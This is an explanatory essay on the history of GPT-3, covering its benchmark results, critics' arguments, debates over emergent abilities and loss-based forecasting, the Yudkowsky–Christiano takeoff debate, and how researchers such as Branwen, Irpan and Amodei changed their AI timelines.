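It was unclear whether GPT-3 learned new skills from the examples in a few-shot prompt or only used them to identify which of its existing skills to apply. Brown and colleagues thought the answer varied by task, since a model must already know French to translate into it. Their best evidence for learning came from artificial puzzles. In one, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters in a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8 percent of these with an instruction alone, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with a hundred. It could almost never restore a reversed word,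 even with examples. GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are usually longer than a letter, and this makes spelling puzzles harder for it.

### Arithmetic and fake news articles

The arithmetic tests had ten types of problem, with 2,000 random problems of each type, and only an exactly correct answer counted. The prompts contained 50 solved problems.

| Problem | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | The 13-billion model |
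|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% | about half |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% | about half |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | under 10% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% | under 10% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% | under 10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% | under 10% |

Under the January compute law, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 12 percent. With the same increase, answers to three-digit addition problems went from rarely correct to correct four times in five. Nobody had published a curve that could have predicted the arithmetic scores. Researchers later named such jumps emergent abilities and argued about whether they are real or a product of the scoring.

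Memorised answers can't explain much of GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic. The researchers searched the training data for the three-digit problems in two common formats and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, a mistake in calculation rather than recall. But the search would have missed sums printed in a table or written out in words.

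For the news test, the team took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had four of the models write articles of about 200 words to go with them. A script selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and were asked who or what had written each one. The paper reports results for all eight model sizes. Readers classified 76 percent of articles correctly for the smallest model, 61 percent for the second-smallest, 68 percent for the third, 55 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 percent for GPT-3. Guessing would give 50 percent. With articles of about 500 words, the figure for GPT-3 was again 52 percent.

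Only 12 percent of judgements on the most convincing fake article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, were right. The test measures style, though. The model had no information about the events behind the headlines, so it invented the details, and readers who weren't checking facts had few clues that an article was fake. Even with the smallest model, people judged wrongly about a quarter of the time.

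### Failures and leaked test questions

Many of GPT-3's worst results came from tasks that require comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that people wrote specifically to defeat language models. All the smaller models scored about 33 percent on it, which is also chance. On the hardest round, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system's score, and the paper calls this "signs of life".

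Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, while the best systems at these tasks read in both directions. They also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, even though it set a record on one published test of that kind.

Brown and colleagues were also more doubtful about scale than the paper's reputation suggests. They wrote that scaling up pure text prediction "is likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with a different approach, such as learning goals from people, reinforcement learning or training on images. Their view is closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one that *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes to OpenAI.

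A model trained on web text may have seen the test questions. OpenAI tried to delete overlapping text before training GPT-3, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, the team flagged every test item that shared a run of words, usually 13, with the training data, and scored the model on the remaining items. The check flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed.

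On three reading-comprehension tests, over 90 percent of the items were flagged for possible overlap with the training data, but in every case the team inspected by hand, the data contained only the source passage, without the questions or answers. They found stronger evidence of leakage in the Winograd test of pronouns, where 132 of the 273 items were in the training data in another format. GPT-3's score fell by 2.6 percent when the team removed the flagged items, and they marked that result with an asterisk. The method would miss a real effect of memorisation if the unflagged items happened to be easier. The team acknowledged this but thought it unlikely, since it would have to happen on many tests at once.

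### "A disappointing paper"

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner and enthusiastic user of GPT-2, published a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". He argued that GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what much larger models could do, which people had not known before. In his view, everyone knew this by 2020, and GPT-3 only showed it again at a larger scale.

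He objected most to the claims about few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, GPT-3 improved with one example but, as he read the plot, hardly at all with more. Brown and colleagues described the same plot as steady improvement. He was also puzzled that the arithmetic tests used 50 worked examples, since anyone who can add doesn't need that many to recognize that the task is addition. He thought the most prominent result should have been a different experiment, in which the model read the definition of an invented word and then used it in a sentence. The team had tried this only a handful of times and never measured a success rate.

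In the comments under the post, nostalgebraist wrote that the loss followed a remarkably smooth and predictable trend up to 175 billion parameters, while the task scores were uneven. On ANLI, WiC and most of the reading tests, he saw curves that had nearly flattened well below the scores of fine-tuned systems. He found the trend more encouraging on other tasks, such as Winogrande and translation, and thought the results on several were too noisy to judge.

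A commenter replied that OpenAI had predicted with GPT-2 that scaling up the same design would produce more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. Nostalgebraist did not dispute this, but he had already expected it. They disagreed largely about how much a confirmed prediction is worth, which depends on how likely one thought it beforehand. Another commenter asked him what he would have predicted for a model of this size. He said better scores, with fine-tuned systems still far ahead on most tasks, which is a fair description of the results. The commenter answered that this was hardly more than expecting existing trends to continue, and that no one could have predicted the curves for individual tests.

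### The demonstrations of July 2020

Researchers paid GPT-3 little attention at first. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes an announcement with no blog post or media campaign, which "appears to have sunk almost without a trace", and says the public noticed GPT-3 only when OpenAI let some outsiders use it. In July 2020 OpenAI began admitting selected applicants to a private test of its API, which let their own programs send text to the model, and they posted the results. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* took a tweet by Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, as typical of the response: "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future."

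Branwen, one of the users, got GPT-3 to write poems, jokes and JavaScript tutorials in which the code mostly worked. He urged people to read such samples as well as the paper, because he thought no one would expect them from scores on the Penn Tree Bank or LAMBADA. Although he was one of the most committed believers in the loss curve, he thought the curve and the benchmarks left out something important.

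In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection by nine philosophers, Zimmermann wrote that some in the technology world hoped or feared that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. She counted OpenAI's chief executive among the more cautious voices. In February 2021, MIT Technology Review's *Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now* said that no AI since AlphaGo or the chess computer Deep Blue had so captured the public's imagination. The loss curve, public since May 2020, had not reached a comparable audience.

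### Marcus and Davis look for mistakes

The best-known attack, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), appeared on 22 August and presented a handful of prompts that GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, someone needs to get a dining table through a narrow doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. In a third, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit.

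They concluded that GPT-3 learns how words relate to one another and nothing about the world, and that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit" since GPT-2. Their examples show that fluent text can hide bad reasoning. But they are weak evidence for the comparison with GPT-2, because the critics did not run GPT-2 on the same prompts, although both models had failed one question about clothes left at a dry cleaner. When Brown and colleagues tested models of different sizes on the same task, the larger models often did much better.

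Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, and published the full list. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access. They called the totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt the game handled well. They kept no record of how many they discarded, so nobody can work out a success rate for all the prompts they wrote.

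Some of the marking is also debatable. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. It's hard to say what the correct continuation of such a strange opening would be.

### Why samples mislead in both directions

Enthusiasts and critics were both choosing examples from GPT-3's outputs. If a model writes a good poem one time in ten, a user who generates twenty poems has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one good one to post. Readers who see only that poem can't distinguish this model from one that succeeds every time. A critic can likewise collect failures from a mostly reliable model.

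Filtering is only part of the problem, since a bad prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. When GPT-3 simply continues the cranberry story, the drinker dies. When the prompt first explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and offers "dangerous" and "safe" as options, GPT-3 picks "safe". Settings can also change its answers. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door when it was set to always produce the most probable continuation. With some randomness, it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

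WiC shows the same effect on a formal benchmark. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings without good results. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post reported that another user, Matt Brockman, had since closed half the gap by rewording the prompt, with no further training. WiC had been nostalgebraist's first example of a curve that had gone flat, so part of the flatness came from the prompts.

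Marcus and Davis answered that nobody knows in advance which wording will work, so a correct answer to a carefully built prompt does not make the system trustworthy. They were right about trust, because a person who wants advice on what to drink needs a model that answers correctly however the question is worded. For a forecaster, though, one reliable prompt is enough to show that the model has the ability, and later training might make that ability easier to elicit. A failure could mean that the ability is missing or that the prompt was wrong, so a list of failures is a weak guide to what a larger or better-trained model will be unable to do.

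Another weakness of samples drawn through a company's interface is that the system behind it can change. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, described a nonsensical question about a correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier produced elaborate, made-up explanations for the correlation, but on a later attempt every answer was that there was no known reason for it. The writer also returned to some of Marcus and Davis's prompts. An outsider can't tell whether the model has become better at reasoning or OpenAI has corrected the particular answers that critics made famous.

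## Whether a falling loss predicts new abilities

The scaling laws of 2020 predict a language model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token. No scaling law has a term for the abilities a forecaster cares about, such as translating a contract, finding a bug or doing research. Forecasting these from loss requires the further claim that a lower loss brings new abilities soon enough to matter.

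### Why better prediction should require more ability

Text records the results of almost every kind of thinking. A model can complete "once upon a" from memory, but it has to do the arithmetic to put a high probability on the answer to an unfamiliar sum, and it has to follow a proof to predict the next line. Models learn easy patterns such as spelling and stock phrases early because they turn up everywhere, so hard cases make up more and more of the remaining loss. On this view, the last small reductions in loss require the most knowledge and reasoning.

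These gains can be tiny, as with the pronouns in Branwen's example. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 90 percent, its average loss falls by about 0.00002 nats. Kaplan and colleagues found random variation between runs about a thousand times larger than that, so a model could learn to add without any visible change in its loss curve.

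The critic who had called GPT-3's paper disappointing, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
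4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably more intelligent.

He accepted the first three and disputed the fourth. Most of the abilities that people care about might depend on a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it. The scaling laws could then hold in every test without any affordable model having those abilities.

Branwen had seen the same gap. He wrote, in a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, that the argument from prediction had never convinced him by itself, because many algorithms achieve intelligence in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed his mind because it was so much more capable than GPT-2. The fourth step therefore depends on how much more capable GPT-3 was.

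### What a better score measures

Nostalgebraist thought the evidence on this question was poor. A few-shot score depends on whether the model can do the task and whether it can tell from the prompt what the task is. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score can overstate the gain in ability.

He drew on experiments on translation from French by another GPT-3 user, janus. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it had often repeated the French or produced an empty line instead of attempting a translation. When it did attempt one, the result seemed about as good as it was with examples. GPT-3 seemed able to translate already, and the examples seemed to help mainly by making clear that translation was the task.

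The comparison with BERT, an older Google language model, bothered Nostalgebraist more. A fine-tuned version of BERT about 500 times smaller than GPT-3 matched it on most of the tests Brown and colleagues used to compare them. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had revealed, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little. Nostalgebraist first wrote that nobody knew which was true. He later added that researchers had found a way to tune prompts automatically, which made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. So GPT models could do more than ordinary prompts had shown, although he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

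He predicted that future models would make fewer mistakes without becoming intelligent in any new way, but his criticism of the tests doesn't depend on this prediction. He was less sure of it than the title suggests, since he published the post in November 2021 as an abandoned draft from July and noted that he no longer endorsed all of it.

### Projecting test scores from the loss

If loss predicts ability, test scores plotted against loss should follow a regular curve that a forecaster could extend. Lukas Finnveden tried this in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), using the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper.

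He plotted the few-shot scores against each model's loss and used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take. He didn't plot the scores against model size because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones could use efficiently. This made the small models look unusually good for their size, so plotting against size would understate the benefit of scaling.

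Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. When plotted against loss on a logarithmic axis, scores in most categories rose in nearly straight lines and at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend in smaller models predicted. But scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat among the small models and then rose steeply, and scores on ANLI, a test written to be hard for language models, had barely started to rise even with GPT-3. Finnveden thought arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that a model could do reliably once it had learned how.

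The projection assumes that models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden assumed this without testing it. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training models of several sizes on different amounts of text. Models with equal loss scored about equally, provided that the text collection, the tokens and the network design stayed the same. This is good evidence that loss predicts test scores within one family of models, but it doesn't justify comparing the losses of models from two laboratories that train on different text.

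Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, which flatten as they approach the maximum score. He preferred the S-curves as a middle estimate, though he suspected they were slightly pessimistic. He estimated that GPT-3's compute would cost a little over $1 million at 2020 prices. Near-maximum scores across the tests seemed to need at least 1,000 times as much compute, or around $1 billion, and he would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough. He thought it more likely than not that models would reach those scores with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better methods, even allowing for possible shortages of data, might reduce this to $10–100 billion, and another five to ten years of falling hardware prices might reduce it to $1–10 billion.

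He thought a model at that level could easily be adapted to customer service, routine assistant work and simple research help, but probably not to most of the economy. He also warned that models often do well on a benchmark by exploiting statistical quirks in its questions. He would be more impressed by one model that did well on nearly all the tests, given a few examples, than by a system fine-tuned for one of them.

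Scores on at least some tests improved faster than Finnveden expected. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scored 96.3 percent on the harder set of ARC science questions in 2023, up from GPT-3's 51.5. On Winogrande, the pronoun test, it scored 87.5 percent, up from 77.7. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at under 100 times GPT-3's. Some of the gain came from better methods, which Finnveden had expected to matter, so the result is only a rough check on his curves.

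### Abilities that appear at a certain size

The regular lines in Finnveden's graphs are averages over groups of tests, and individual tests can behave quite differently. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a developer can predict a large model's loss before paying to train it, but not which particular abilities it will have or what people will do with it. One example was GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit addition. They argued that being able to predict the loss encourages companies to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable abilities and uses make the consequences hard to anticipate.

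These sudden gains are usually called emergent abilities, after the 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Wei, Tay and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected examples from several laboratories, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and university-level exam questions. In each case, models below some size scored near chance, and larger models scored well above it.

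"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" cites WiC, a word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. DeepMind's Chinchilla also failed, but Google's much larger PaLM beat chance. PaLM reads only from left to right, as GPT-3 does, so GPT-3's flat curve did not show a limit of that design. A score at chance also did not prove that the smaller model lacked the ability, since a reworded prompt had already improved GPT-3's score on WiC.

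These results challenged nostalgebraist's argument that language models improve at everything gradually. He reasoned that training penalises a model most heavily where its predictions are worst, so extra capacity should go first to its greatest weaknesses. He expected a model that understood something 10 percent of the time to improve to 11 percent, and GPT-3's arithmetic was the only exception he knew of. When he published the draft, he added a correction citing early results that the organisers of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, had presented in May 2021. Scores improved smoothly on two tasks and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on two others.

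### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

A model can improve gradually at predicting tokens and still begin to succeed at a task suddenly. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. The chance of success is then p^10.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
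|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

The middle column rises by the same amount in each row, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with p = 0.5 would most likely get none right, and the researchers would record that it lacked the ability. If the model improved to p = 0.6, its score would be almost the same.

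Longer tasks make the effect stronger. In a comment under nostalgebraist's post, janus considered a 100-token task in which any bad token ruins the result. A model that gets 90 percent of tokens right almost never succeeds. At 99 percent accuracy it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 90 percent. Janus therefore expected sudden gains in usefulness even from models that improved smoothly.

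Nostalgebraist replied that writing a page of prose also takes many steps, yet the quality of prose improves gradually with model size. He suggested that even small models choose an acceptable next word nearly every time, so multiplying the success rates of the steps has little effect. Ability jumps only when a larger model moves the success rate per step through the range where the product changes quickly. He also saw how this could explain a jump in arithmetic, since a network may carry out a sum as a series of operations in successive layers, each of which can fail.

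Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the published jumps in ability result from how answers were scored. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the exact-answer rule. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

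Nostalgebraist had found something similar with American presidents. OpenAI researchers had reported that a model with 100 million parameters named George Washington as every president, while one with 3 billion got their order right. Nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and checked how they ranked the possible next names. The smaller models often ranked the right name in their top ten but not first. A test that accepts only the first guess would miss this partial knowledge.

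This objection accounts for some of the jumps but probably not all of them. GPT-3 got 80 percent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got under 10 percent. If each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, its accuracy per digit would have to rise from below 46 percent to about 93 percent, which is still a steep improvement for 13 times the parameters. Du and colleagues also found tests on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

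Strict scoring often suits users, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. But a forecaster who looks only at the strict score misses the warning that partial credit would have given. To use that warning, the forecaster has to choose the partial-credit measure in advance and know what score on it the task requires.

Later critics have questioned whether a jump in a score should be called emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has acquired higher-level properties that allow a simpler description of its behaviour. A sudden rise in test scores does not establish this, and researchers would need to examine how the network's internal workings have changed.

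### Was GPT-3 a jump?

The best-known argument about whether GPT-3 broke with the past is Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online debate held that September between two writers on AI risk. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, expects AI to become gradually more useful, with visible economic effects well before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the decisive change to be abrupt.

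Christiano held that models improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in scale, and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said that many abilities appeared at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Neither had published a detailed forecast of GPT-3 beforehand, and Yudkowsky complained that it was easy to be unsurprised in retrospect.

In the comments, Matthew Barnett posted a graph of the best perplexity scores on the Penn Tree Bank over time. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but he estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two. Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score. He argued that nobody had known in advance which abilities would come with a given perplexity, so nobody could have predicted few-shot learning or useful programming by extending the trend.

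He also objected to treating a trend as a cause. In his view, progress consists of many S-curves, each from a method that improves quickly and then levels off, and the overall trend stays straight only if someone finds the next method in time. Go programs based on tree search had stalled before AlphaGo. A line drawn through both makes AlphaGo look like a continuation of earlier progress, although the older programs never reached the level of human champions. Yudkowsky agreed, and asked whether the gradualists were playing a "shell game" by pointing to a smooth line whenever a visible ability jumped.

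Christiano rejected this. He was willing to forecast revenue, jobs and benchmark scores as well as loss, and he said people usually extrapolate trends in the tasks they care about. Barnett thought sharp breaks between perplexity and practical measures would be rare. He had some evidence from Google's 2020 chatbot Meena, whose replies received almost linearly higher human ratings for sense and specificity as perplexity fell. Another commenter compared the loss curve to the falling cost of transistors. Nobody could have predicted the smartphone from that trend, but it was still a good reason to expect large changes.

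Much of this dispute comes from plotting different quantities:

| What the graph plots | How GPT-3 looks |
|---|---|
| Loss against training compute | Close to the existing power law |
| Penn Tree Bank score against date | One or two years early |
| Average of 11 task categories against loss | In line with smaller models |
| Average of all tests, each counted equally | Progress speeds up at the end |
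| Three-digit addition against model size | A jump from under 10% to 80% |

Whether GPT-3 looks like a sudden jump depends on a graph's horizontal axis as well as its vertical one. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model before it, so its performance stands out when plotted by date but fits the trend when plotted by compute. Finnveden noted that a sudden increase in spending can cause a sudden increase in performance even when the underlying trend is steady. The result also depends on how scores are averaged. When he counted every test equally, scores accelerated at GPT-3's size, partly because arithmetic contributed ten tests while the typical category contributed only four or five. Most of the acceleration disappeared when he gave each category equal weight.

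In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The rate of progress is constant, but people can only draw the smooth curve once they have found the right thing to measure.

Christiano had the better case on averages, since GPT-3's were close to what smaller models implied. Branwen and Yudkowsky were right that in 2020 nobody could use those averages to forecast particular abilities. Finnveden's curves were a serious attempt to do this for existing benchmarks, but they could not predict performance on tasks nobody had yet thought to test.

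The debate led to one testable forecast. Yudkowsky and Christiano each estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Christiano started below 4 percent and settled on about 8 percent. He also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. Neither system solved the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule.

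The gold medal favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence from a single event. It is even weaker evidence on whether loss predicts ability, because both companies had added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning to models already trained to predict text.

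## First-person accounts of changed minds, 2019 to 2022

GPT-3 changed some people's minds about the pace of AI progress, and several of them described how it happened. Their accounts can establish that such changes happened but give little idea of how common they were. For each person, it helps to know what they believed before, how far their views moved, what moved them, and whether they wrote at the time or years later. Most had seen both trend evidence, which consists of measurements at many scales that fall on a curve, and demonstrations, which are single outputs that show what one model can do now.

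### Gwern Branwen and the curve that did not bend

Branwen wrote about his change of mind in 2020 and 2022 and talked about it in 2024, so his account is the easiest to check for consistency. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he recalls that when he became interested in AI in 2004, he thought little of the people who expected enough computing power to produce intelligence. Nobody had an algorithm that could use the power, and their projections looked to him like numerology. By 2020 he had concluded, "I was wrong and they were right."

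GPT-3 also overturned his more recent belief that the curves for language models were starting to bend. He concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be worth building, at a cost of roughly $10 million to $100 million in 2020 prices. He guessed from the graphs that models would solve Winogrande, the pronoun test, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

A straight line could not settle all of his doubts. He had worried that a network might spend its capacity on memorising surface facts and never learn to reason, and the loss could keep falling even if that happened. Samples are more direct evidence on that question, and he told readers to look at OpenAI's random samples or, better, at his own. He must have added the mention of his own samples later, since OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 only from June. The essay is dated May 2020 but also mentions the situation in October,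 so it is a contemporary account with some later additions.

Branwen gives a wrong number when he writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. He got the 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on web text, so it is in bits. The 1.73 comes from the power law in the GPT-3 paper and is almost certainly in nats, because the January formula, which uses nats, gives 1.76 for the same compute.

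| Units | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Branwen has them | 3.32 (bits) | 1.73 (nats) | 48% |
| Both in nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Both in bits | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |

The 25 percent figure is itself only approximate, because the two losses were measured on different text. But a halving was never plausible. Under the power law he used, it would take nearly two million times the compute, and GPT-3 used about 260 times as much as a typical run of a GPT-2-sized model.

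The mistake doesn't affect his main observation, that the curve had not bent. He calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by a further 30 percent, to about 1.24, and asked what that could bring if a 50 percent fall had brought so much. With the units corrected, the next fall is 28 percent, slightly larger than the last one, though it needs a bigger multiple of compute. The correction also means that GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than he believed.

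Four years later, Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, described changing his mind more gradually, with "no real eureka moment". He had followed the blog of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg extrapolated from growth in computing power to predict a first generalist system around 2019 and human-level AI by 2030. After AlexNet's success in 2012, Branwen began to notice datasets and models growing, and researchers moving from one graphics chip to two and then to eight. GPT-2's ability to summarise when prompted shook him. He then treated GPT-3 as the crucial test, reasoning that if scaling were bogus, such a large increase in size should produce an unimpressive paper. A chart of few-shot learning in the first pages convinced him. He said he wrote the essay because the dismissive reactions on Twitter made him angry.

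The two accounts mostly agree, but the interview leaves out his doubts of early 2020, when he thought the curves had begun to bend. People tend to remember a neater story than the one that happened, so the essay is the better source on this point. In both accounts the trend came first and GPT-3 confirmed it, and the chart and the samples then convinced him that the gains were worth having. He gave no probabilities in either, so we can't tell how much his view changed.

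### Alex Irpan's two forecasts

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher interested in robot control, gave numerical forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his August 2020 post *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, meaning at least 95 percent of it.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | His 2015 forecast | His 2020 forecast |
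|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan's median moved only five years earlier, from 2050 to 2045, but the probability he gave for 2045 or earlier rose from 10 to 50 percent. The rise was so large because his 2015 forecast had put 40 percentage points in the five years before 2050, a spacing he later called "absurdly skewed". Some of the change therefore corrects a badly shaped forecast. He also widened the gap between his 10 percent and 90 percent dates from 25 years to 35, because research had surprised him more often than he thought it should. The surprises went both ways, since transfer learning (reusing what a model has learned on one task for another) had progressed more slowly than he expected.

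His other reasons concern trends in machine learning practice. He had assumed that progress would stall for lack of labelled data. He compared the OpenAI scaling laws with Baidu's earlier ones and calculated that a model ten times larger needs 4 to 50 times as much data, which would take an absurd amount of work to label by hand. But by 2020, methods that learn without labels had improved much faster than he expected, for images as well as text. GPT-3 had learned from web pages that nobody had checked sentence by sentence.

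He also decided that he had neglected improvements in researchers' tools, after Yudkowsky had suggested in an essay that researchers judge AGI impossible because it looks impossible with their current tools. And he raised his estimate of the share of progress towards AGI that would come from compute, rather than better algorithms, from 50 to 65 percent. This shortens a timeline because consumer demand worldwide drives hardware, while ideas depend on the size of the research community.

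It's less clear how much GPT-3 contributed. Irpan says that he had already changed his estimates before people started playing with the model, and that GPT-3 prompted him to write the post. The July demonstrations therefore can't have caused his new dates, but the GPT-3 paper, public since May, could have. He found the demonstrations striking, especially one in which a user described a page layout in words and got working code, and he called the results qualitatively better than he had expected. But he wrote that GPT-3 by itself was no reason to change radically what he thought possible.

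He also noticed that the scaling laws would contradict each other at about 10^12 parameters, less than ten times GPT-3's size. He took this to mean that improvement would continue at a different rate. Performance had scaled over the two orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so he thought it would not be strange if it scaled over two more.

He thought the biggest shift was that in 2015 he had no idea how anyone would build AGI, and in 2020 he could imagine a route, given luck. Loss curves and samples may both have helped, though neither directly shows a person such a route. He said the particular years he chose came from gut feeling, so they show the direction and rough size of the change but are not precise measurements.

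### Dario Amodei and the bad French translations

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 before leaving at the end of 2020 to co-found Anthropic. He has explained several times how he became convinced that scaling mattered, with a different emphasis each time.

In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), the investor Anjney Midha asked what in the early scaling-law experiments had made Amodei so confident. Amodei said the moment for him was seeing GPT-2 in 2019. His team gave the model five examples of English-to-French translation, then a sixth sentence in English, and GPT-2 translated it. The French was terrible, almost worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. He recalled that some people saw a bot that translated badly, but his group saw the beginning of something they could keep scaling up without limit.

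The demonstration alone does not explain his view, because both groups saw the same bad French. His group differed in expecting a bigger model to do better, and he had expected that for some time. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017, starting in the speech-recognition group at Baidu. He tried the simplest experiments he could think of, such as adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and saw very consistent patterns. At first he assumed they were peculiar to speech, but then he saw them in the video game Dota and in robotics, where most people blamed poor results on a lack of data and looked no further.

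In that interview, Amodei said that GPT-1, GPT-2's smaller predecessor, had "solidified" his view. With a little extra training, the same model could translate, solve logic puzzles and do other tasks, so he thought a good language model was already halfway to everything else. In 2025, at CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he no longer mentioned the translations. He said that he and his colleagues had measured the trends in 2019 and 2020, when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the trends would hold for models costing $100 million to $10 billion.

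The gains from scale probably influenced Amodei more than the translations did, and documents from the time support this. He co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the growth in training compute, its 2019 GPT-2 announcement forecasting further gains, and the scaling-law paper of January 2020. The translations added evidence that a model trained only to predict text could learn a task from a pattern in its prompt, which loss curves had not shown.

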